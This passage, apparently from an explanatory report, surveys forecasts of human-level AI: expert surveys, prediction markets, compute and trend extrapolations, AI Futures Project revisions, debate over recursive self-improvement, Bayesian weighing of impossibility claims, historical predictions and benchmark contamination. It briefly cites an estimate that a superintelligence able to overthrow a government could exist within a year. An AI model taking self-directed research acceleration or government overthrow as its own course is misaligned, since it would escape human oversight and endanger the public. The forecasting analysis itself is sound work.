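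| Inventing a training method as good as a recent human one | Not reached | No model fully solved Epoch's test of this in October |

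## Forecasts of human-level AI

Published dates for human-level AI range from 2027 to 2116. Some of that spread exists because forecasts address different questions. A machine may be able to do a job years before employers use it, and employers may use it for years before the economy changes much. The rest comes from disagreement about the evidence and from differences in method. Forecasters survey experts, run prediction markets, estimate how much computation a mind requires, or extrapolate past trends.

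### Surveys and panels of experts

In October 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts ran what was probably the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 participants from six leading venues. A journal published the full results in 2025. The survey included questions about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour", which arrives when the same is true of every occupation. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

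An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that outdoes people at every task should be able to do every job. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart. In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to a requirement for "economic deployment" as well as capability. But the survey asked when occupations would become automatable, which can happen long before anyone automates them. (Language models drafted most of the review under human direction, so its descriptions of other work need checking.) Perhaps people think of puzzles and exams when asked about "every task", but of nurses, judges and plumbers when asked about "every occupation". The same group gave inconsistent answers, so neither date can be reliable to within a decade or two.

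The answers are also unstable over time. *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, lists the date for full automation as 2138 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The 48-year shift between the last two dates took place over about 14 months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each survey participant gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves. Both steps involve judgement. For example, if three people put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%, the mean is 40% but the median is 20%. Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of the question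 can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. It includes AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

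The institute reports a median expert forecast of 2050, which assumes that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The experts' median probability for that condition was 80%. Multiplying the two medians, which is only a rough guide, gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, if one interpolates between the panel's conditional figures of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional date of 2047.

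A 2025 question asked the panel what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert answered 23%. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected its report after readers objected. The two figures would match if the experts expected all panelists to agree in 2030 on whether the scenario had happened, but people can disagree about what has happened even after the event.

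The panel's experts evidently expected growth in AI time horizons to slow down sharply, or did not extrapolate the trend at all. In April 2026 the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks was about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes only 1.4 doublings, or about ten months if the horizon doubles every seven months.

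Experts had also expected mathematics to move more slowly. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. This happened in less than a year. Surveys are still useful for showing how much informed people disagree. The same report found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

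### Forecasting platforms and markets

Platforms such as Metaculus publish a rule for settling each question and combine the forecasts of anyone who takes part. The stricter of Metaculus's two best-known AGI questions requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and do well on exam questions and programming problems. According to Sarma and colleagues, the predicted time to AGI on questions of this kind fell from about 50 years to about five by 2025, even on questions that require robotics.

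A precise rule lets people check who was right, but it may not measure what they care about. Current models would have little difficulty with the exam questions, so the resolution date may depend on the model car and on whether anyone organises the Turing test. A system could fail at the car and still do most office work, or pass every part and be unable to hold down a job. The Manifold question is easy to settle because it is only about what researchers will say in the next survey, but it provides no new evidence about machines.

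Prices on real-money markets also need adjusting, because they depend on more than how likely traders think AGI is. Suppose a contract pays a dollar in 2040 if AGI exists by then, and traders think this is 50% likely. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay only about 25 cents for it, because the money would be tied up for 14 years. Some traders may also pay less because they think a dollar will be worth much less to them in a world with AGI.

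### Brains, chips and electricity

Compute-based models estimate how much computation human-level AI would need and when somebody will be able to afford it. Many start with the brain, which has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each synapse passes on between 0.1 and one signal a second on average. If imitating one signal takes between one and 100 arithmetic operations, the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith arrived at this range in a 2020 report, and thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second was more likely than not to be enough. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much of the cell's chemistry a program would have to imitate.

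Running a mind takes less computation than training one. A person of 30 has lived for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second their brain has done about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 20 times that to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023 and was far from human-level. Either the brain does more than this estimate assumes, or current training methods produce much less learning per operation, as the enormous amount of text they need suggests. Because the requirement is uncertain, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, known as "biological anchors", used several estimates of it. The largest was the computation that evolution might have needed to produce human brains, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations, which is 10<sup>17</sup> times the figure for a single lifetime.

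The model turns a computation requirement into a date by forecasting how much developers will spend, how much computation a dollar will buy, and how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount needed. According to a recent retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a related model, were about right on spending and the price of computation. But they assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Cotra's figure came mainly from one study of an image-recognition network.

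An error of that size can shift a forecast by several years. Suppose human-level AI needs a million times the computation of today's largest training run, and physical computing power doubles every year. Effective computing power would reach the target in about 14 years if algorithms improve by 30% a year (2.6-fold annual growth), or in about eight years if they improve by 200% (sixfold growth).

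Electricity supply limits how fast companies can increase their computing power. Suppose a company's largest training run draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the company quadruples its computing power every year and chips do 40% more work per watt each year, its largest run will need about 190 gigawatts after five years, or around 40% of average US electricity use. Growth has to slow before then unless companies find another source of power or far more efficient chips.

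Companies can also get more chips by taking a larger share of those available, but not for long. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that about a third of the computing capacity coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two companies took all of it, they would get about three times as much. After that, their growth would depend on how fast manufacturers could build chips and whether investors would pay for them.

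### Extending a trend

The simplest forecasts assume that a measured trend will continue. In early 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings from there is

log<sub>2</sub>(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8.

If the time horizon doubled every seven months, as in the older trend, it would take 27 months to reach a month-long horizon, around May 2028. Doubling every four months would shorten that to 15 months, around May 2027.

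The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so reaching a working month could take 1.3 to 5 doublings, or five to 20 months at four months per doubling. Later models are closer. A model with a 40-hour horizon, about what Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, needs only two more doublings, or about seven and a half months at the latest pace.

So far, forecasters have usually chosen too slow a trend. A speaker in MIT CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* used the seven-month doubling time to predict that a model would have an even chance of completing a full day's work in early 2027. METR's estimates passed eight hours about a year before that. The writer Benjamin Todd describes making a similar error in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In early 2025 it was unclear whether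 the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the slow trend and the fast one, but progress stayed on the fast trend.

Even a perfect extrapolation would predict only a score on METR's tasks. Forecasters would still have to decide which score corresponds to human-level AI, allowing for the gap between benchmarks and real work.

### The AI Futures Project's model

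The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to answer that question with a model of how AI would automate AI research. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over the research and becomes superhuman during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that this was faster than the group's middle estimate. At the time, the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, put his median at 2028.

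In December 2025 the group published a new model with three stages, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). AI first automates coding, then "research taste", the judgement to choose good experiments, and after that uses its improved abilities to improve itself further. The main milestone of the first stage is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group estimated how far away this was mainly from METR's time horizon, but also used forecasts of computing power and the number of human researchers.

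Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have revised their median dates for this milestone twice since then:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. New models had kept to the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland his to 4.5. Impressed by Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. This second change was purely a matter of judgement, and at four months a doubling, it alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

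By August the group had come to see that requirement as the model's biggest weakness, since nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any would. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to measure the distance: the revenue of the leading AI company, and "uplift", or how many times faster AI makes the company's programmers. Their simple version of the uplift method has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's estimates were:

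- Programmers currently work twice as fast with AI as without it.
- The extra speed, which is uplift minus one, doubles every five months.
- An Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20.

The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log<sub>2</sub> 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The calculation is clear, but its first input, the uplift from AI, is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR considered this an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated about 4. With the other inputs unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 delays the forecast for the Automated Coder to about May 2029, and a starting uplift of 4 brings it forward to about September 2027.

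All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason for more confidence. He had chosen the inputs by judgement without working out the results, so the agreement is some evidence for those dates. But his general sense of how fast AI is moving could have influenced all his inputs. The forecasts also had very wide ranges. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

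The group also compares events with its original scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed. They later raised this to 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%. At 65%, the scenario's takeover of research would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

### November's revision

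Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

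Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A factor of 1.1 would be barely noticeable, but 2.9 would be extraordinary.

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

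1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the growth and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour. To find methods two to three times as fast with the same computing power, a company needs four to nine times as much labour.
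3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra's rough total is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which is consistent with the estimate. Cotra compares the effect to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes outside. But the estimate depends on the uncertain factor of two. If the true acceleration is smaller, the required labour falls steeply.

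Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows things down. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder and requires that a company would prefer a research staff made up only of such AIs to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2029 at 50%. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

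They support the new date with several simple extrapolations, which mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extends the share of research tasks that AI performs at Anthropic, and another extends the uplift that Anthropic's staff report. These extrapolations are less independent than they seem, because nearly all the new evidence comes from one company, and much of it from its employees' impressions or from METR's partly redacted assessment. When the authors keep their full model and select only the runs that match METR's estimate, the median date is February 2027. But the model had given that estimate less than a 4% chance, so it may be flawed, and they have not determined how.

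### Whether AI research will speed itself up

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, was long one of the best-known sceptics of early dates for human-level AI. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he writes that AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and may match the best experts in every field by 2030.

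Mathematics was a major reason. Patel grants that AI has been better at solving set problems than at inventing new theories or asking deep questions. But he argues that people in mathematics mainly want theories, and value a solved problem largely for the understanding it brings, while AI companies want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. So the patient search through combinations of known ideas that solved so many mathematical problems would be even more valuable in AI research.

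The comparison is weakest on how results are checked. Lean can reject a bad proof with little computation, but testing a training method takes expensive runs, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Lucky runs can also be mistaken for progress, as happened in Epoch's test of AI researchers. Patel's conclusion could still be right if agents become better at running experiments, but the record in mathematics does not establish that.

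Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about what happens after AI automates AI research. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the two discuss a "software-only singularity", in which AI repeatedly improves itself with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert this way before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

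A hypothetical example shows why this is so hard to settle. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its software's efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do in a given time. Suppose also that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because the AI finds the easiest ideas first. Each doubling then takes 1.5 / 2 = 75% as long as the previous one. If the first takes six months, the second takes four and a half, and any number of doublings would take less than two years in total.

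Now suppose, as in Cotra's simple model, that experiments matter as much as labour and that the chips available for them stay the same. Doubling the labour then produces only 1.41 times as much research. Each doubling takes 1.5 / 1.41 = 1.06 times as long as the last, so progress slows. More efficient software might also let the same chips run more experiments, which would push the result back towards an explosion. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to know which case applies, and Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify much confidence in an explosion.

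The two men's forecasts are closer than their headline dates suggest. Someone with a median of 2040 can still think there is a one-in-five chance of superhuman AI within about two years, and both men agree that their probabilities do not differ hugely. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano falls between them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gives a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows AI down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year.

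Some of these disagreements will soon be easier to judge. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes that forecast testable and argues that it will probably fail. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and AI-controlled robots will fold laundry at about human speed. Both could happen without an intelligence explosion, so stronger evidence will be whether research at several companies keeps accelerating while their supply of chips does not.

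### Capability, deployment and economic effect

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: AI can do the work, organisations use it to do the work, and society changes as a result. Most of the early forecast dates are for the first stage. The AI Futures Project asks what a company's best model could do, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks about a system on sale at a reasonable price. Neither forecast requires employers to replace anyone.

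In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and changed how people worked in them. Hospitals, courts and banks will likewise need time to change their procedures. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulators and customers will also want evidence that the systems are safe.

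Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a related argument in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier episode of Patel's podcast. They compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, which required new developments in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. On this view, even very intelligent machines would be only one of many things needed for a comparable change.

Patel has not changed his mind about current models in ordinary jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because it lacks the basic ability to learn on the job. He expects automated AI research to produce better systems that can. His date for AI researchers is therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how hospitals adopt new technology.

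Forecasts disagree about whether much more capable AI would shorten the delay before adoption. A program that could learn a company's procedures by itself, as a new employee does, would spare the company much of the reorganising that factories needed when they adopted electric motors. Hospitals would still need clinical trials, and regulators would still require as much evidence. Adoption would probably be fastest in software and other work that people already do on computers, and slowest where it depends on buildings, machinery or law.

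Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached an annual revenue rate of $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The $100 billion equals only about 0.3% of American GDP, and Todd also reports no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters predicted. The lack of large effects is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it is weak evidence against early dates for capability, since someone who expected superhuman AI in 2027 would not have expected large effects in 2026 either.

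Lifland and colleagues assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, whereas a survey participant asked when AGI will exist has to allow for wars, laws and deliberate pauses. Lifland and colleagues also urge companies to pause or slow down. If companies did, 2027 could pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and nobody would know whether the model had been right.

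## Weighing impossibility arguments against evidence of progress

Anyone who forecasts human-level AI assumes that it is possible. Someone who finds an impossibility argument persuasive, but also sees machines doing more every year, has to decide how much weight to give each. Probability theory provides a way to combine the argument with the evidence of progress, and to identify cases in which that evidence is irrelevant.

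### A procedure

Four steps are enough for most claims that machines cannot do something:

1. State whether the claim is about a limit in principle, a limit in practice, an architecture limit, or only what no machine has done yet.
2. Ask what the claim predicts that its denial does not. If both lead you to expect the same observations, no observation can help you choose between them.
3. Check whether the argument would also rule out something that people do, or that machines have already done. If so, at least one of its steps is wrong, even if nobody has found out which.
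4. Change your confidence according to how much better one side predicted what happened.

The second step can be hard when the argument is philosophical. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, recommend looking for a testable prediction anyway. They consider Bruce Edmonds's argument, based on the no-free-lunch theorems, that no intelligence can do better than average in every circumstance. This still allows a machine to outdo every person in every situation a person will ever meet. They also extract a prediction from Lucas's argument about Gödel's theorem, that self-reference will cause trouble in advanced AI and programmers will have to deal with it. This prediction is much more likely to be true than Lucas's own conclusion, but it no longer implies that AI is impossible.

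A dispute about betting on horses illustrates the third step. Dreyfus (1965) argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that a machine could never consider everything that might decide a race, such as whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, so it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert (1968), an AI researcher at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that any person will also sometimes do worse than another intelligent person. He thought Dreyfus had shown only that machines could not have a superhuman, infallible intelligence. Guerzhoy makes the same kind of check against something machines have already done, objecting that the Ingenia theorem would also make it intractable to classify photographs.

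### A worked example

Suppose that before 2026 you thought there was a 30% chance that some limit kept machines from doing research-level mathematics. AI systems then settled several famous open problems. To update your estimate, you need to judge how likely such results were if the limit existed (say 5%) and if it did not (say 50%).

The 5% is not zero because a defender of the limit could have expected a few famous problems to be easier than they looked, or people to supply the crucial ideas. The 50% is not 100% because machines might have been capable of such work in principle but needed another 30 years of development. In 1,000 imaginary cases, these judgements give:

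| | Results by 2026 | No such results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit exists | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| No limit | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| Total | 365 | 635 | 1,000 |

The results did appear, so only the first column matters. The limit exists in 15 of those 365 cases, so your belief in it should fall to

15 / 365 ≈ 4%.

Without such results, the second column would apply, and your belief would have risen to 285 / 635, or about 45%.

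The result depends on your starting belief and on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Here the observation is 10 times more probable if there is no limit, so odds of 30 to 70 in favour of a limit become 3 to 70, or about 4%. Someone who began with a 90% belief in the limit would end at about 47%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree because they started with different beliefs.

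Nobody measured the 5% or the 50%, so the answer is only as reliable as those estimates. But the calculation makes it easier to see where people disagree. Someone whose probability for the limit fell only from 30% to 25% must think the results were about 1.3 times as probable without the limit as with it. One can then ask why they expected a limited machine to do so well.

People who believe that machines will never *understand* mathematics, whatever they prove, may expect exactly the same proofs from machines as people who deny it. In that case, a new machine proof has a likelihood ratio of 1, and someone who gave the claim a 30% probability before seeing the proof should still give it 30% afterwards. Progress in proving theorems therefore can't refute the claim, but the claim also gives no reason to expect machines to fail at proving them.

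It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 10 against a claim, would lower its probability from 30% to about 0.4%. But results from one model are far from independent, because a single advance in training may explain all of them. Hundreds of theorems from the same system deserve more weight than one, but not hundreds of times more.

### Proofs and their premises

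A record of successes is not evidence against a conclusion validly proved from true premises. Even if a program correctly determined whether each of a billion other programs halts, it would be no more likely that some program can solve the halting problem in every case. If someone is already certain of a limit, evidence that changes the odds by any finite factor will leave them certain.

People are seldom certain of the premises, however. If an argument is valid, its conclusion must be at least as probable as all the premises being true together. Three independent premises that are each 80% likely have a 51% chance of all being true, so the conclusion must be at least 51% likely. Conversely, if evidence has reduced your belief in the conclusion to 4%, you can give no more than a 4% chance to all the premises being true. At least one of them is then probably false, but you still have to find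 out which.

Serious disputes about impossibility are therefore about premises. The arguments of Lucas and Penrose depend on the disputed premise that mathematicians can know their own reasoning to be sound, and a new benchmark score has little bearing on that. The Ingenia theorem depends on the disputed premise that learning human behaviour is as hard as the worst cases of learning in general. A system that learned to behave like a person would be direct evidence against this premise.

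Van Rooij and colleagues predict that the systems they call "decoys" will fail rigorous tests. Without this prediction, they could call every system that did well a decoy, and no test could count against their claim. But somebody has to specify in advance which tests are rigorous, or a defender can always decide afterwards that the tests a machine passed were not.

### Claims that machines would fail

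Turing (1950) listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, falling in love and doing something really new. He noticed that people usually offered no support for these claims, and suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, did one narrow job and were useless for anything slightly different. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

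Turing thought that many of these limitations came from a lack of storage. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare. An ordinary laptop now stores more than a billion times as much.

Dreyfus had better evidence, because he looked at what real programs did. He observed that early success in the field was repeatedly followed by unexpected difficulty. In 1960, for example, a ten-year-old beginner beat a well-known chess program in 35 moves. Dreyfus attributed the difficulties to three abilities that he thought digital computers lacked: using information at the edge of awareness, telling the essential from the inessential, and tolerating ambiguity. He thought programs could make only slight progress in activities such as chess and Go. He considered translating between natural languages and recognising varied or distorted patterns entirely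 out of their reach, and concluded that "the boundary is near".

Dreyfus also wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". While his next paper was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and he lost badly. According to Papert, Dreyfus protested that the sentence was a statement of fact, not a prediction. It may well have been true of the programs that existed in 1965. But he had also made the much stronger claim that significant progress would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", and Greenblatt's program ran on an ordinary digital computer.

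IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 19 years later.

Impossibility claims about language have held up no better. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no imaginable program could work out that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen", said of a child's toy box. A reader has to know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Current language models interpret the sentence correctly, although it is so famous that their training data probably includes discussions of it.

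Dreyfus was right that the methods of 1965 would stall, and the programs that eventually learned to translate and to recognise faces were neural networks rather than collections of hand-written rules. He also quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that such tasks might need a computer whose parts do not perform simple, easily described functions, which is a fair description of a neural network. But these networks run on digital computers, so Dreyfus had found an architecture limit and wrongly extended it to every program a digital computer could run.

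Papert had identified this mistake in 1968, when he complained that Dreyfus concluded from the failure of one algorithm that the problem had no solution. Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do.

### Forecasts that came too early

The optimists' record is just as poor. On 14 November 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn and that create". The published version is Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon predicted that within ten years:

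- a digital computer would be the world chess champion;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics considered beautiful;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

The chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten. The theorem prediction came true in 1996 if one counts a program's proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, and took longer if one requires a more famous theorem. According to RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020), Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines had not reached that point by 1985 and still have not.

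Researchers had this early confidence partly because they underestimated how hard it would be to understand the mind. Most of them regarded ignorance of how people think as a minor problem they would overcome in a matter of years, according to a history of the field quoted in Open Philanthropy (2016).

Armstrong and Sotala studied the record more systematically, using a collection of 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. Expertise apparently helped forecasters little. The experts' dates were often 50 years apart, and 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%).

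Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Among 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death. They prefer the explanation that people forecast well when they soon find out whether they were right, which forecasters of human-level AI almost never do. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues similarly complained that the field still has too few settled forecasts to judge anyone's calibration.

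Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, which is fairly predictable, from progress that requires a new insight, which is not. Their example of a problem requiring insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they wrote that mathematicians rarely try to predict when anyone will solve such a problem. Alpöge and Claude proved it fourteen years later. An argument that AI "needs a breakthrough" is therefore a reason to give a wide range of dates, but not by itself a reason to favour a late one.

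### Which claims people remember

The way people collect examples makes impossibility claims look wrong more often than they are. A claim that machines will *never* do something has no deadline, so one success can refute it but no period of failure can confirm it. Suppose that critics made 100 such claims and machines have refuted 30 so far. Every claim that experience has settled was false, but the overall error rate could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

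A proof can also show that sceptics are right, but people rarely count those cases. The halting problem is undecidable, so no programmer will ever write a program that solves it, yet few lists of mistaken sceptics mention this successful prediction. People also tend to forget sceptics who were right about timing. Anyone who doubted in 1965 that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967 was correct, but people are more likely to remember Dreyfus's loss to a chess program.

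Failed forecasts are a biased sample too. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and these, like the others, tended to name dates about 20 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala took this similarity as a sign that newer forecasts might have the same errors. The similarity is weak evidence, because a forecast could only have failed by 2012 if its date had come by then. A prediction made in 1970 for 2050 might be just as careless, but it would not be on the list.

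The record is best used as a reason to distrust very high confidence on either side. It cannot replace examining a particular argument, because a proof can be sound even if earlier ones by other people were flawed.

### Contamination and Goodhart's law

Evidence of progress can also mislead. A benchmark score is supposed to show that a model can solve a kind of problem, but the test's questions or answers may have been in the model's training data, which is called *contamination*. Because companies train language models on much of the public internet, a published test can enter the data in many ways, such as through forum discussions of its answers. Landgrebe and Smith cite experiments in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and some commercial models filled in its text correctly. That is hard to explain unless the question was in their training data.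 A review of 55 studies, which Landgrebe and Smith also cite, found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a limit exists, and a model then scores highly on a public test. If memory alone could produce that score, the score may have had a 40% chance of occurring even with the limit and a 60% chance without it. Your belief should then fall only to about 22%, instead of the 4% in the earlier example. Contamination weakens the evidence by making a high score more probable under both hypotheses.

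A test score can become misleading even if nobody has seen the questions. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised Goodhart's law to say that once people aim for a high score, it becomes a less accurate measure of what it was meant to assess.

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models, is an example. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study that found some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If each version's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 20 equally good versions will score about 19 points too high on average, even if the company has improved nothing. Visitors also favor answers that sound persuasive, which may not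 be correct.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that none of this supports their claim that general intelligence in machines is impossible. An inflated score doesn't show that a model has an ability, but the model may still have it.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether AI could do software engineering. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the unfixed code and a description of the fault, and has to fix it. Hidden tests then determine whether the fix works.

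By early 2026 the best score had risen by only six percentage points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. It took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

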